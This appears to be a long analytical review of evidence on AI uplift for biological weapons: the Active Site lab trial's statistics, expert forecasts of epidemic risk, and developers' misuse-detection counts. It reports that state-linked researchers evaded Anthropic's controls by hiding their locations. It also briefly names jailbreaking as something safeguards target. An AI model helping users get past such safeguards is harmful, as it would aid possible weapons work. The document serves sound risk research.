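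The participants knew which group they were in, but the people assessing their work did not. Two coordinators collected samples under code names, mixed the two groups' samples together and passed them on. Instruments did most of the assessment. This makes the outcome more trustworthy than those in the desk trials, where specialists read written plans, because a count of living cells depends much less on the assessor's impressions.

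The Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' industry body, partly funded the study and had a representative on its advisory board. Hong and colleagues state that funders had no authority over the design. Blinding and early registration of the main outcome also left the funders little room to influence the result.

### Results by task

The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Five people in the internet group and four in the model group did so.

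| Outcome | Internet only | With models | One-sided P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.759 |
| Micropipetting | 78% | 82% | 0.329 |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | 0.752 |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 0.192 |
| RNA quantification | 7% | 10% | 0.290 |

The P values are one-sided, so only a difference in the model group's favour can be significant. None of the differences is significant at the 5% level, but the model group did better on four of the five tasks.

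The clearest sign that the model helped came from cell culture. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of the model group succeeded, compared with 62.5% of the internet group (P = 0.025). The model group also finished about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts.

The p-value of 0.025 calls for some caution. It leaves out people who dropped out, and dropping out can depend on how the work is going, though each group lost about the same number, so the distortion is probably small. It also comes from one of several comparisons. A Bonferroni correction for the four individual tasks the researchers had listed as secondary outcomes would lower the threshold to 0.0125. Hong and colleagues chose not to correct because each task tests a different skill. Even so, the speed, the number of attempts and the success rate all point the same way, and a modest benefit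 in cell culture seems more likely than not.

The figures also illustrate why risk models need conditional probabilities. Multiplying the internet group's success rates for the three core tasks gives 1.2%, or about one person out of 76, but five people completed all three. Participants who succeeded at one task were much more likely to succeed at the others, partly because ability varied and partly because nobody could start virus production before succeeding at cell culture. A risk model that treated the tasks as independent would have underestimated the novices' chances of completing all three about fivefold.

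### What the researchers decided in advance

Some of the trial's findings come from analyses the researchers fixed before it began, and others from analyses they added later.

| When the researchers decided | What they decided |
|---|---|
| Before participants started | The main outcome, the use of a one-sided test, and an intermediate milestone for each task |
| After the start, but before learning who was in which group | The exact statistical test, a lower threshold for virus production, the analysis of time to success, and most subgroup comparisons |
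| Afterwards, or as exploration | The pooled estimate across tasks and the analysis of progress step by step |

The changes in the middle row are less worrying than they might seem, because nobody making them could see which group they would favour. Hong and colleagues cut the threshold for virus production to a fifth of the original because they had been able to give participants only small amounts of material, and they set the new threshold to match what their own staff could achieve. As a result, 14 people in the model group succeeded at the task but only 10 reached its milestone, which was supposed to be easier.

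The best-known figure from the later analyses is a 1.42-fold increase in success (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), which is a prediction for a hypothetical "typical" task of this kind. Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks, assuming that the models' effects on different tasks are related. This allowed them to use the many successes in cell culture to inform the estimates for tasks that few people completed. For the core sequence that participants attempted, the same calculation gives a 1.32-fold increase (0.69 to 2.35).

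Both estimates are above 1 even though one fewer person in the model group completed the core sequence. This is reasonable, because a difference of one person is weak evidence and the individual tasks provide much more information. But the estimates depend on whether help with one task predicts help with another, and the results for cell culture and cloning were quite different. The researchers calculate a roughly one in five chance that models did not help with the core sequence at all.

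Hong and colleagues also broke the last four tasks into 22 steps, such as starting the task, requesting the right materials and producing a first sample. The model group was ahead at 21 of them, though the figure in Active Site's summary is 16 of 17. In a separate calculation, the probability that models helped people get further was 81% to 96%, depending on the task.

The count of 21 out of 22 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the steps are not separate tests. Anyone who reaches the fourth step has already passed the first three, so if models merely encouraged more people to start, the model group could stay ahead at most of the later steps. The count also depends on where the researchers put the steps. Ten people in each group reached the registered milestone for virus production, but the step analysis used a more lenient version of that measurement. At the other three milestones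 the model group was ahead, though not significantly. Overall, there is reasonably good evidence that models helped people start, but only weak evidence that they helped people finish.

### Why "no significant difference" is not "no effect"

Statistical power is the chance that a trial will produce a significant result if an effect of a given size is real. The Active Site trial had much less power than the researchers had planned.

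The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the core sequence. At those rates, about 75 people in each group would have given 90% power. Their estimate for cell culture in the internet group, 53%, was very close. But they had expected 58.5% of that group to succeed at cloning, and 18% did. For virus production they had expected 42%, and the actual figure was 12%.

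How large an effect could the trial have detected? Suppose that the true success rate is 6.6% with only the internet and 20% with models. The standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it would vary by chance from one trial to the next, is then

> √(0.066 × 0.934 / 76 + 0.20 × 0.80 / 77) ≈ 0.054

For a one-sided test at the 5% level, the observed difference has to exceed 1.645 standard errors to be significant. For that to happen in 80% of trials, the true difference has to be 0.84 standard errors larger still, or about 2.49 in total. With a standard error of 5.4 percentage points, that is 13.4 points, the gap between 6.6% and 20%. The trial therefore had 80% power only if models tripled the success rate. The same approximation gives its power for smaller effects.

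| True success rate with models | Compared with 6.6% | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 times | 19% |
| 13.2% | 2 times | 39% |
| 20% | 3 times | 80% |

The exact test the researchers used is a little stricter. With five successes in the internet group, it would have required 13 in the model group. If models doubled the success rate, the expected number would be about ten, so this trial would probably have missed an effect that doubles the expected harm in a risk model. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling, the researchers would have needed about 250 people in each group.

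Despite its low power, the trial was informative. Once the data are in, the confidence interval is a better guide than power to how large the effect could be. For the main outcome, it runs from a loss of 9.9 percentage points to a gain of 6.9. A gain of 13 points, which the trial had a one-in-five chance of missing, now looks very unlikely. The upper end is also below the ten points that Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, assumed in his bioterrorism model, although he was describing a future AI system and people with science degrees. Most experts who had forecast the result expected a larger effect.

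The low success rates are the drawback to the advice from Los Alamos. A task that hardly anyone can finish with only the internet leaves plenty of room for a model to help. But if hardly anyone finishes with a model either, the main result depends on a handful of people, and one or two lucky participants can reverse it. Enough people reach the intermediate steps to compare the groups, though these steps are further from the outcome that matters.

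### Wrong advice from the models

The effect may have been small because text cannot teach manual skill. Participants' reports give this some support, since both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. But more than half of the internet group learned without a teacher to keep human cells alive, a task that experts had expected to depend heavily on tacit knowledge. Participants struggled more with cloning and virus production, and cloning begins with work on a computer.

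Hong and colleagues found that models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials for cloning. The model group first requested materials sooner than the internet group but was no better at requesting the right ones. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told the Hindustan Times that models often quickly produced plausible answers that turned out to be wrong.

In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a closer look at the conversations and laboratory notebooks. The paper concentrates on an early part of the cloning task, in which participants had to work out which of 17 pieces of DNA would make the plasmids they needed, and which method to use. This takes no manual skill, so a model should be most useful on this kind of problem.

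In the original analysis, 60 people in the model group requested materials and 56 requested the right ones. Only 12 produced the correct plasmids, which suggested that most had failed during the lab work. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, only some of which were right, so Rodriguez and colleagues checked what each person had used in their last attempt. Of the 60, 27 had used the wrong pieces and another four had chosen the wrong method, which left 29 who could have succeeded.

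The success rate at the bench was therefore 41% (12 of 29) rather than 21% (12 of 56). Hands-on skill was still a serious barrier, since 17 of the 29 failed. But nearly twice as many people, 31, had already failed because of a choice they could have made correctly without touching any equipment.

If all 60 had made the right choices and then succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 of the 77 people in the model group (32%) would have completed the task, compared with 18% of the internet group. This estimate is probably too high, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. A wrong choice in a notebook also doesn't prove that a model recommended it, since participants sometimes asked vague questions or left out necessary information. We would also need to know how often the internet group made the same mistakes to explain why the two groups did equally well.

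Rodriguez and colleagues report that models frequently gave incorrect advice and performed poorly when prompts were badly written. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes and are less sensitive to wording. The reduced sensitivity may matter more for novices, who often don't know which details to include. A new trial might well find more uplift, although better answers to the same questions do not show that a novice could produce a plasmid.

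The way participants used the models probably limited the effect too. They sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% never uploaded an image, though images might have helped with questions such as whether their cells looked healthy. Those who used the models more were not clearly more successful at cell culture, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a substantial benefit. Between the second week and the eighth, people with models came to see them as less helpful, while people without them became more convinced that they were missing out.

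### What the trial left out

Active Site gave every participant a fully equipped laboratory, while a real attacker would have to set one up and obtain the materials. The trial's success rates are therefore weak evidence of how many novices could complete a whole project on their own. The rates are also for a virus that is generally simpler to make than influenza.

Other features of the trial may have made the models look less useful than they could be. Participants could use them only during sessions, and the rules forbade studying the tasks at home. They had only eight weeks to learn both laboratory work and how to get good advice from a chatbot. Nobody had software that combined a model with specialised biology tools. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

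The trial also cannot show how much a model would help someone with more training. It found no sign that prior biology experience changed the effect on cell culture, but all the participants were close to being beginners. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, calls the evidence on uplift in laboratory tasks mixed and suggests that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. The review also notes that software that lets a model plan and use other tools can make it more capable.

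No comparable public trial of novices using 2026 models seems to have appeared by November 2026. Hong and colleagues cite earlier laboratory work by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but describe the existing studies as small, short or both. OpenAI has worked with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, on a different kind of experiment, in which GPT-5 suggested improvements to a cloning protocol over several rounds of laboratory work. Such an experiment can show whether a model has useful ideas about practical biology, but not whether a beginner could carry them out.

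### Cost and timing

In a post for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Righetti puts the cost of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. He estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million and LAB-Bench $2.9 million, so the cost of a laboratory trial is comparable to that of a major benchmark. A benchmark is cheap to run again on a new model, but this advantage shrinks if models outperform the experts within months and the benchmark can no longer rule out dangerous capabilities.

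Righetti thinks skilled staff are harder to find than money. Setting up the trial took four people more than a year, and involved designing and testing the tasks, obtaining ethical approval and recruiting volunteers. Most of the costs are fixed, and letting participants use one more model adds little. Comparing several models separately would cost more, because each model would need its own group of participants.

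The timing is a more serious problem. Companies usually have a few days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, but this trial lasted eight weeks after a long period of preparation. Four new frontier models appeared during it. GPT-5 became available to participants only at the 28th of the 39 sessions, and Claude Opus 4.1 at the 35th, so the results mostly concern models already on the market when the trial began. The paper came out six months after the last session, and the analysis of the conversations came almost nine months after that.

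Righetti suggests running a trial about every six months, separately from any particular release. Companies would continue to use benchmarks for each new model, and the trials would show how far to trust them. If another trial found a gain of, say, 15 percentage points, the low baseline from 2025 would make it much easier to interpret. (A trial of the same size would have about an 86% chance of detecting such a gain.)

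Romero-Severson and colleagues similarly propose using a few large trials to find the exact points at which models help or mislead people, then turning those points into tests that evaluators can repeat on every new model. The choice of DNA pieces in the cloning task is a good candidate for such a test because it stopped many participants and evaluators can check the answer without a laboratory.

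A trial every six months would still leave each new model in use for some time before anyone knew how much it helped novices. Righetti considers this delay tolerable if misuse is unlikely in the meantime and the developer can tighten its safeguards afterwards. The developer would therefore need to have those safeguards ready before the result arrives. This approach does not work for open-weight models, because a developer cannot recall copies people have already downloaded.

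## Expert surveys and forecasts

A laboratory trial can measure how many novices succeed in making a plasmid, but not how many people will attempt an attack in 2028, and past attacks are too rare to supply that number. Estimates of the overall risk therefore have to rely on expert judgement. Righetti's report for GovAI quotes the risk researchers Aven and Renn, who called expert judgement "the main source for reducing epistemic uncertainty" about terrorism, meaning uncertainty from missing knowledge rather than chance.

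The Lugar survey of 2005 was an early attempt to quantify the risk. Experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50%. A single forecast of 50% can't be proved wrong, because it fits an attack and no attack equally well. But it was more specific than much of the writing on terrorism, which Bakker, cited by Righetti, described as "rather vague and imprecise predictions".

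### How structured elicitation works

Expert elicitation is a structured way of collecting such estimates. It starts with a question precise enough that people could later agree on the answer. "What is the probability that a human-caused epidemic will kill more than 100,000 people in 2028?" is much better than "Will AI cause a pandemic?", although the organisers still have to say whether a laboratory accident counts as human-caused.

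Participants first answer separately, so that a senior or talkative colleague can't pull everyone towards one number. Then they compare reasons and revise. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 had two rounds of discussion and revision, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). About 170 people, half of them superforecasters and half specialists, worked through 59 questions. They first discussed and revised their forecasts within their own groups. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of specialists for the second round.

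Expert panels can also set priorities without estimating probabilities. *Experts 'scan horizon' to help prepare governments for next major biosecurity threat* (2021) describes an international team that proposed issues, scored them anonymously, discussed them and voted on a list of twenty priorities. Such a list helps a government decide what to examine, but it can't be used to calculate risk.

The surveys include superforecasters because specialists know the subject but may have no practice in estimating probabilities. Superforecasters qualify by forecasting accurately in geopolitical tournaments. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) cites research in which Mellers and others found that superforecasters stayed accurate over several years.

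Finally, the organisers combine the answers, and their choice of method can greatly change the result. Suppose five people give probabilities of 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 10%. The median is 0.3% and the mean is 2.3%. Most studies report the median because it keeps one extreme answer from dominating. But if the person who said 10% has a fair chance of being right, the median leaves out most of the risk. The organisers can avoid choosing a method by publishing all the answers, but a reader who needs a single number must still decide how to combine them.

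### Estimates with and without capable models

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises what the institute calls the largest study of expert views on how language models might enable the use of biological weapons. The institute surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. The experts included staff of leading molecular biology laboratories, attendees of workshops on AI and biosecurity, and think-tank researchers, and 27 of them reported expertise in both biosecurity and wet-lab biology. The survey took place between December 2024 and February 2025, according to an article republished by Wish Pittsburgh.

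Participants estimated the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then revised their estimates for thirteen hypothetical scenarios. In each, tests in early 2026 had shown that models had a particular capability. Participants also considered what difference safeguards would make.

| Situation | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| No condition stated | 0.3% |
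| Models match the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | 1.5% |
| Models enable half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on models and on DNA orders | 0.4% |

The chance of at least one such epidemic in a decade is about 3% at a constant annual risk of 0.3%, and about 14% at 1.5%. The superforecasters' answers on the capability questions were similar to the specialists', which is mildly reassuring because the two groups often disagree. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that superforecasters in the 2022 tournament generally gave lower probabilities of biological catastrophe than specialists did.

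The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% probably reflects faster AI progress in general, not only the VCT score. Participants were estimating the risk in a world where models had reached that score by early 2026, and most of them didn't expect it until after 2030, so AI in that world would probably have advanced faster than they expected in other ways too. A participant's overall estimate has to be an average of the risk if models reach the score and the risk if they don't, weighted by how likely each outcome is. Someone who answered 0.3% overall and 1.5% if models reached the score could therefore have thought that outcome at most 20% likely, even if they put the risk otherwise at zero, since 0.2 × 1.5% = 0.3%.

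Models had reached this threshold by April 2025. The institute and SecureBio compared models with five teams of virologists and found that OpenAI's o3 matched the top-performing team. The institute thinks models have probably also reached another of its thresholds, giving strong answers to long written questions about biological threats.

Taken literally, the experts' answers imply that the estimate for 2028 should now be 1.5%. But when the institute surveyed a panel about the Active Site trial later in 2025, the median estimate for almost the same event was again 0.3%. The panels differed, and some respondents may not have known o3's score. Respondents may also have decided that the test was a poorer guide to danger than it had seemed when the result was hypothetical. Either way, a company can't determine its model's risk just by looking up the model's test score in the table.

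The safeguards in the last row cut the added risk by about nine-tenths, from 0.95 percentage points above the baseline to 0.1. They include measures against jailbreaking (tricking a model into giving answers it should refuse) and a legal requirement that companies that make DNA screen customers and orders. The fuller description of the scenario also requires frontier models to be proprietary, which the summary of key findings omits, so the 0.4% estimate assumes a world without open-weight frontier models. The estimate also depends on the participants' opinions of how well the safeguards would work, since they had no trial to go on.

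### Predicting the Active Site trial

Unlike forecasts about 2028, forecasts about a laboratory trial can already be checked. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes how the institute asked 77 people to predict the Active Site result before anyone knew it. They predicted what share of novices would complete all three core laboratory tasks, with and without models.

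| Median forecast | Internet only | With models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% | 10 points |
| All 47 specialists (virologists and biosecurity experts) | 20% | 40% | 20 points |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 points |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 15 points |
| **Actual result** | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points |

Chance in a small trial can't explain all of the forecasters' error. If 16% of novices with models could complete the tasks, as the median superforecaster predicted, the probability of seeing four or fewer successes among 77 people would be about 0.4%. For novices with only the internet, chance could explain the gap between the result and the superforecasters' prediction of 8%, or even the full panel's 12%, but not the virologists' 30%.

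Superforecasters came closest on both success rates, and Parry and colleagues conclude that they were the most accurate group. Their advantage is less clear for the effect of the models, which the trial was meant to measure. Superforecasters expected models to double the success rate, while virologists expected an increase of only a third, which was closer to the actual result. The virologists' big mistake was expecting nearly a third of beginners to succeed with only the internet.

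The groups were also small, and none of the differences between them was significant at the 5% level in the institute's tests. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the forecasters, the order of the three groups stayed the same in more than 75% of the samples. They describe this as robust, but it leaves a fair chance that another panel would have produced a different order.

Hong and colleagues cite research showing that forecasters tend to overestimate treatment effects in social science studies, which may explain some of the error. The trial's own planners overestimated both success rates by even more than the panel did.

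### How the estimates moved

Before the result, the 77 forecasters also estimated the risk of a human-caused outbreak (including accidental releases) in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or cause $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

Three months later, 65 of the respondents answered again, knowing the result and each other's forecasts. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Because all 65 had seen the result, nobody can separate its effect from the effects of the other forecasts and three months of news.

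The small change in respondents' estimates of outbreak risk is reasonable, because the trial studied novices and an outbreak could also come from a laboratory accident or a skilled attacker. Respondents made much larger cuts to their estimates of how many novices could make a virus from start to finish.

They also said how a repeat of the trial would change their estimates of the outbreak risk. If 25% of novices succeeded with models and 5% without, the median estimate would be 0.7%. If half of the participants succeeded, it would be 1.3%. A tenfold rise in success, from 5% to 50%, would therefore raise the median estimate a little more than fourfold. This may be the most useful part of the exercise for a company or government, because it links a future laboratory result to a level of risk before anyone has a reason to explain that result away.

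### A rare test, but a narrow one

Forecasters in this field seldom find out whether they were right, but here they made numerical predictions and learned the results within months. Righetti writes in his post for METR that how well novices would do had been a major point of disagreement among experts. With the forecasts on record, people could see who had been wrong and by how much.

Together, the trial and the VCT result also show that there is no simple correction for expert error, because the errors ran in opposite directions. One group of experts underestimated how soon models would match a team of virologists on a written test, and a partly different group overestimated how much models would help beginners with laboratory work.

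Neither mistake is strong evidence about the accuracy of the 0.3% estimate, which also depends on other quantities in a risk model, such as the number of attempts, that the trial did not test. The institute ranked the forecasters on twelve questions with known answers and selected the top 15, ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. Although these forecasters were right about the trial, they still disagreed about the outbreak risk. Their median estimate was 0.18%, not far below the full panel's, and the middle half of their answers ranged from 0.01% to 0.725%.

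Scoring forecasts against outcomes won't settle the matter soon either. A common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, counting an event as 1 and no event as 0. If 2028 passes without such an epidemic, a forecast of 0.3% scores 0.000009 and a forecast of 1.5% scores 0.000225. Both scores are almost perfect, although the second forecast is five times the first.

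### Objections to the method and replies

Panels are small and aren't random samples. People who attend workshops on AI and biosecurity are probably more worried about the subject than the average biologist. The institute partly addresses this by also questioning superforecasters, who have no professional stake in biosecurity. Small numbers also make the medians unstable, and Parry and colleagues accept that they can't draw definitive conclusions from "a single, somewhat noisy result".

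Adding more people to a survey has limited benefit because they tend to read the same papers and make the same mistakes. If 46 people made independent errors of similar size, averaging their answers would shrink the typical error nearly sevenfold. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the typical error would shrink by less than a third. In the Active Site survey, every group's median answer was too high for both conditions.

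Discussion makes this harder to detect. The forecasters' estimates of outbreak risk were much closer together in the second survey, which Parry and colleagues take as a sign of growing consensus. Some of the convergence may have come from people moving towards the numbers they had just seen. The usual reply is that discussion also spreads real information, and that organisers can keep the first, separate answers for comparison.

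Agreement among forecasters can also be misleading. After seeing the result, they predicted that 7% of novices with models would succeed if researchers repeated the trial in 2026, and the middle half of their answers lay between 6% and 7.5%. In a group of 77, exactly five successes is the only outcome in that range, and it would occur about 18% of the time even if the true rate were 7%. The narrow range reflects agreement on the most likely result and is a poor measure of how uncertain the result is.

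Answers may also depend on how the organisers frame the question. In the institute's first study, the median expert gave a higher risk if models matched a team of virologists on a test (1.5%) than if models enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus (1.25%), even though the second situation sounds far more dangerous. The gap may be noise, or experts may have read the test score as a sign that models could help skilled attackers too. But it suggests that people find it hard to adjust very small probabilities in proportion to what the question describes. Righetti's review of the literature recommends explaining how the estimates were made, including a range of experts and updating the figures when new evidence appears. These steps make odd answers easier to find, but they don't show which of the two estimates to change.

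The hardest objection to answer is that there are no outcomes to check the forecasts against. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* treats the 2022 tournament's forecasts as the gold standard for biological catastrophe, on the grounds that they are "probably the best that currently exist in the world". Even if so, the best available estimate can still be poor. A more practical reply is to ask the same people about nearer events and score their answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel on AI completed three rounds of questions in 2025 and collects written reasons along with numerical forecasts. The Active Site forecasters have also predicted that the success rate with models will reach 11% by 2030, so repeating the trial would test them again.

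## What people do with released systems

Forecasters have to guess how many people will try to build a biological weapon. Once a model is on sale, its developer has some direct evidence, because it can scan much of what users type. But this evidence doesn't measure uplift, because there is no control group. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) gives an example from outside biology. Members of the armed group Boko Haram reportedly asked a chatbot how to modify motorcycles for jumping and then used the motorcycles in an attack, but a good book on the subject would probably have helped them too.

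### What a developer can count

Most developers run automatic filters over conversations, and staff look more closely at some of the flagged conversations. This gives a developer four things to count.

| Count | What it stands for | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious requests | Text that a filter or reviewer considered dangerous | Dangerous aims behind ordinary-looking questions |
| Repeated attempts | Persistence by one account | People who use several accounts or several companies' models |
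| Banned accounts | Decisions that a user broke the company's rules | Users the company never noticed |
| Referrals to authorities | Cases the company considered serious enough to report | Serious cases that it misjudged |

Repeated attempts are probably the most informative of the four. According to NTI's *Risky Business*, OpenAI's research found that building a weapon would probably require weeks or months of questions, so the company looks for patterns over time instead of trying to block every worrying question. But a doctoral student working on a vaccine might also ask about the same virus for months.

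The number of accounts is also a poor guide to the number of people. One account that Anthropic investigated in 2026 served more than a dozen unrelated customers, while another operator returned under new identities within days of a ban. Each company also sees only part of what a person does. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that people who misuse AI seldom stick to one platform and may use different models at different points in their work. Several companies could therefore each count the same person, or each see too little to count them at all.

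Users rarely type their intentions. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) reports that Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, made this point about biological weapons. Some users may not even know what their work is for. Most of the thousands of scientists in Biopreparat, the secret Soviet weapons programme, thought they were doing basic or defensive research.

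### One true case in 10,000

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, and ten of them intend to carry out a biological attack. A detector catches nearly all of the ten and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else. That sounds very accurate, but 0.1% of 100 million is 100,000. The developer ends up with about 100,000 flagged users, and roughly one in 10,000 of them is a true case. (These numbers are invented, as are the others in this example.)

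The detector is still useful, because a flag raises the chance that a user is an attacker from one in 10 million to one in 10,000. But that chance is still far too low to justify calling the police. If one reviewer spent ten minutes on each flagged user, reviewing everyone flagged would take nearly 17,000 hours, or about eight years of full-time work.

If a developer adds a second check that still flags nine of the ten attackers and clears 99% of the harmless users, about 1,000 harmless users remain flagged, and roughly one flagged user in 110 is an attacker. This assumes that the two checks make different mistakes, but both may flag a virologist with a legitimate grant.

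In reality, nobody knows that there are ten attackers, and the developer can't calculate the number by subtracting the expected false alarms from the total alarms. If its estimate of the false-alarm rate is off by 0.001 percentage points, the expected number of false alarms changes by 1,000, a hundred times the number of attackers, so the developer has to investigate individual users.

### Anthropic's disclosure of September 2026

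Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published on 10 September 2026, gives the results of several such investigations. It covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including five cases in biology. Anthropic believed it was the first private company to publish evidence of potential misuse of its own platform for biological weapons.

| Research | What the user wanted from Claude | Did the filters stop it? |
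|---|---|---|
| Making a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity | A grant application | Yes, though Claude later helped edit other documents from the project |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Help with planning, data analysis and writing | Only on the stronger models |
| How poxviruses evade the immune system | A complete grant application, which took about an hour | No |
| A collection of venom molecules and a system for designing new ones | Help building both | Mostly not |
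| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Computational work and progress reports | Mostly not |

The headline of the New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026) fits some of the cases much better than others. In the venom and toxin cases, the filters let most of the work through by design, because Anthropic had built them to keep novices from making known weapons of mass destruction. The company banned these accounts for using Claude in regions where it doesn't offer service, so a count of bans for dangerous biology could easily omit them.

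Anthropic identified the users as working scientists, several of them connected to state research programmes, and wrote, "We do not assert that they intended harm". Its suspicions came partly from context. The work on the mosquito-borne virus was to take place at a military research institute, and the toxin researcher told Claude to keep descriptions vague in official progress reports.

The users in all five cases also hid their locations. This is limited evidence of bad intent, because Anthropic doesn't serve the countries concerned, and a scientist there who wanted Claude's help with crop yields would have to hide too. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls "adversarial state institutions", it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It didn't publish how many of the 35 were worrying or how many accounts it had searched, and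 the figure can't be applied to users in general.

Anthropic was more confident that some of the research was real. It inferred from later documents that the mosquito-borne virus project had gone beyond a funding proposal. In the bird flu case, it thought the plan was at a very early stage but that the group probably had physical samples. It concluded that Claude's help there was limited and mainly clerical, since the researcher had used only Anthropic's weakest models. It based this judgement on reading thousands of messages and had no comparison with what the researcher would have done alone.

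Anthropic took the cases as evidence that state-linked researchers routinely evade its controls to do work with both peaceful and harmful uses, but said the cases did not show an imminent threat made worse by Claude. Some coverage lost these distinctions. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* presents the five cases as "evidence of capability", but Anthropic had used that phrase for its tests of models, which it contrasted with evidence from real users.

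### OpenAI and other developers

The closest equivalent for OpenAI is a July 2026 *Wall Street Journal* report that hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons. According to Pearl's summary, specialists who later reviewed the exchanges judged some of the answers "deadly accurate". OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the requests concerned poisons, so fewer people must have asked about biological weapons than the headline figure. The period is also unclear, because Pearl places the requests in the summer of 2025, while The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* counts them from that summer onwards.

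OpenAI banned the accounts but did not notify the authorities. It refers cases to the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries*, and US law does not generally require more. A Romanian account of the investigation, *ChatGPT, în centrul unui scandal uriaș*, describes a user who asked how to make a toxin and then reportedly mentioned wanting to kill their parents. If that is accurate, a count of referrals can miss even cases where the user stated an intention to harm someone.

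People asked Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok similar questions, but the newspaper could not establish whether they wanted weapons or were testing the chatbots' limits. Neither Google nor any government seems to have published a comparable count of biological misuse by December 2026. OpenAI's regular threat reports count disrupted networks instead. Nimmo (2025) gives a total of over 40 since February 2024, including networks behind scams, cyber attacks and influence campaigns. One network may contain many users, and Nimmo does not give the number of networks OpenAI investigated alongside the total.

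Public incident databases don't solve the problem, because they often draw on the same news. OECD's *AI Chatbots Provide Detailed Instructions for Biological Weapons, Exposing Safety Failures* (2026), an entry in one such database, appeared at the time of the *Wall Street Journal* investigation and describes the same suspended accounts. Adding it to the newspaper's figures would count the same events twice.

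### Attacks and attempts linked to AI

No biological attack or serious attempt at one appears to have been publicly tied to help from AI. Transformer reported in February 2026 that no AI-enabled biological attack had happened, and the coverage of Anthropic's disclosure in September described none. In October, Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* found no public evidence that an AI agent had started a biological weapons project by itself. That claim is narrower because it leaves out people who use AI for help.

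The nearest criminal case is an alleged household poisoning in North Carolina. Police accused a woman of putting prescription drugs in her husband's drink after asking ChatGPT about drug combinations and plant toxins, according to The Independent's *North Carolina woman accused of using ChatGPT to research deadly drugs*. Prosecutors dropped the charges in April 2026 for lack of evidence. The husband has since sued OpenAI, which told reporters it had banned the user and given information to the police, as Hindustan Times' *Wife used ChatGPT to try and poison husband* reports. Even if the allegations are true, the poisoning of one person would provide little evidence about epidemics.

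The link between chatbot use and attacks is clearer for explosives. NBC Los Angeles' *FBI says Palm Springs bombing suspects used AI chat program* (2025) describes two attacks in the United States that year in which officials said the attacker used a chatbot for planning. Investigators found the evidence in chat records after the explosions. They could presumably find similar evidence after a biological attack if they found the attacker and the records still existed.

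The absence of known cases is only mildly reassuring. Thomas Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, points out that nobody knows how many biological plots failed, how many the authorities stopped and how many the plotters gave up as too difficult, according to Enikos, a Greek news site summarising a *New York Times* analysis. Counting plots as well as attacks would not quickly reveal a change either. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, cites a count of more than 40 plots and incidents involving the toxin ricin since the late 1970s, or a little under one a year, none with mass casualties. If they occurred independently at a steady rate, at least one year in five would have two or more, so a couple of extra cases in 2027 would not show that AI had made a difference.

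### Why the number of detections rises

Current and former employees of AI companies told the *Wall Street Journal* that requests about mass-casualty attacks were increasing, according to *ChatGPT, în centrul unui scandal uriaș*. Such requests may be increasing, but detections can also rise because there are more users or the detector is more sensitive. The next table returns to the invented example and assumes, for simplicity, that the detector catches every attacker.

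| Change | Attackers | Users flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 100,010 |
| Twice as many attackers | 20 | 100,020 |
| 20% more users, with the same share of attackers | 12 | 120,012 |
| The detector wrongly flags 0.12% instead of 0.1% | 10 | 120,010 |

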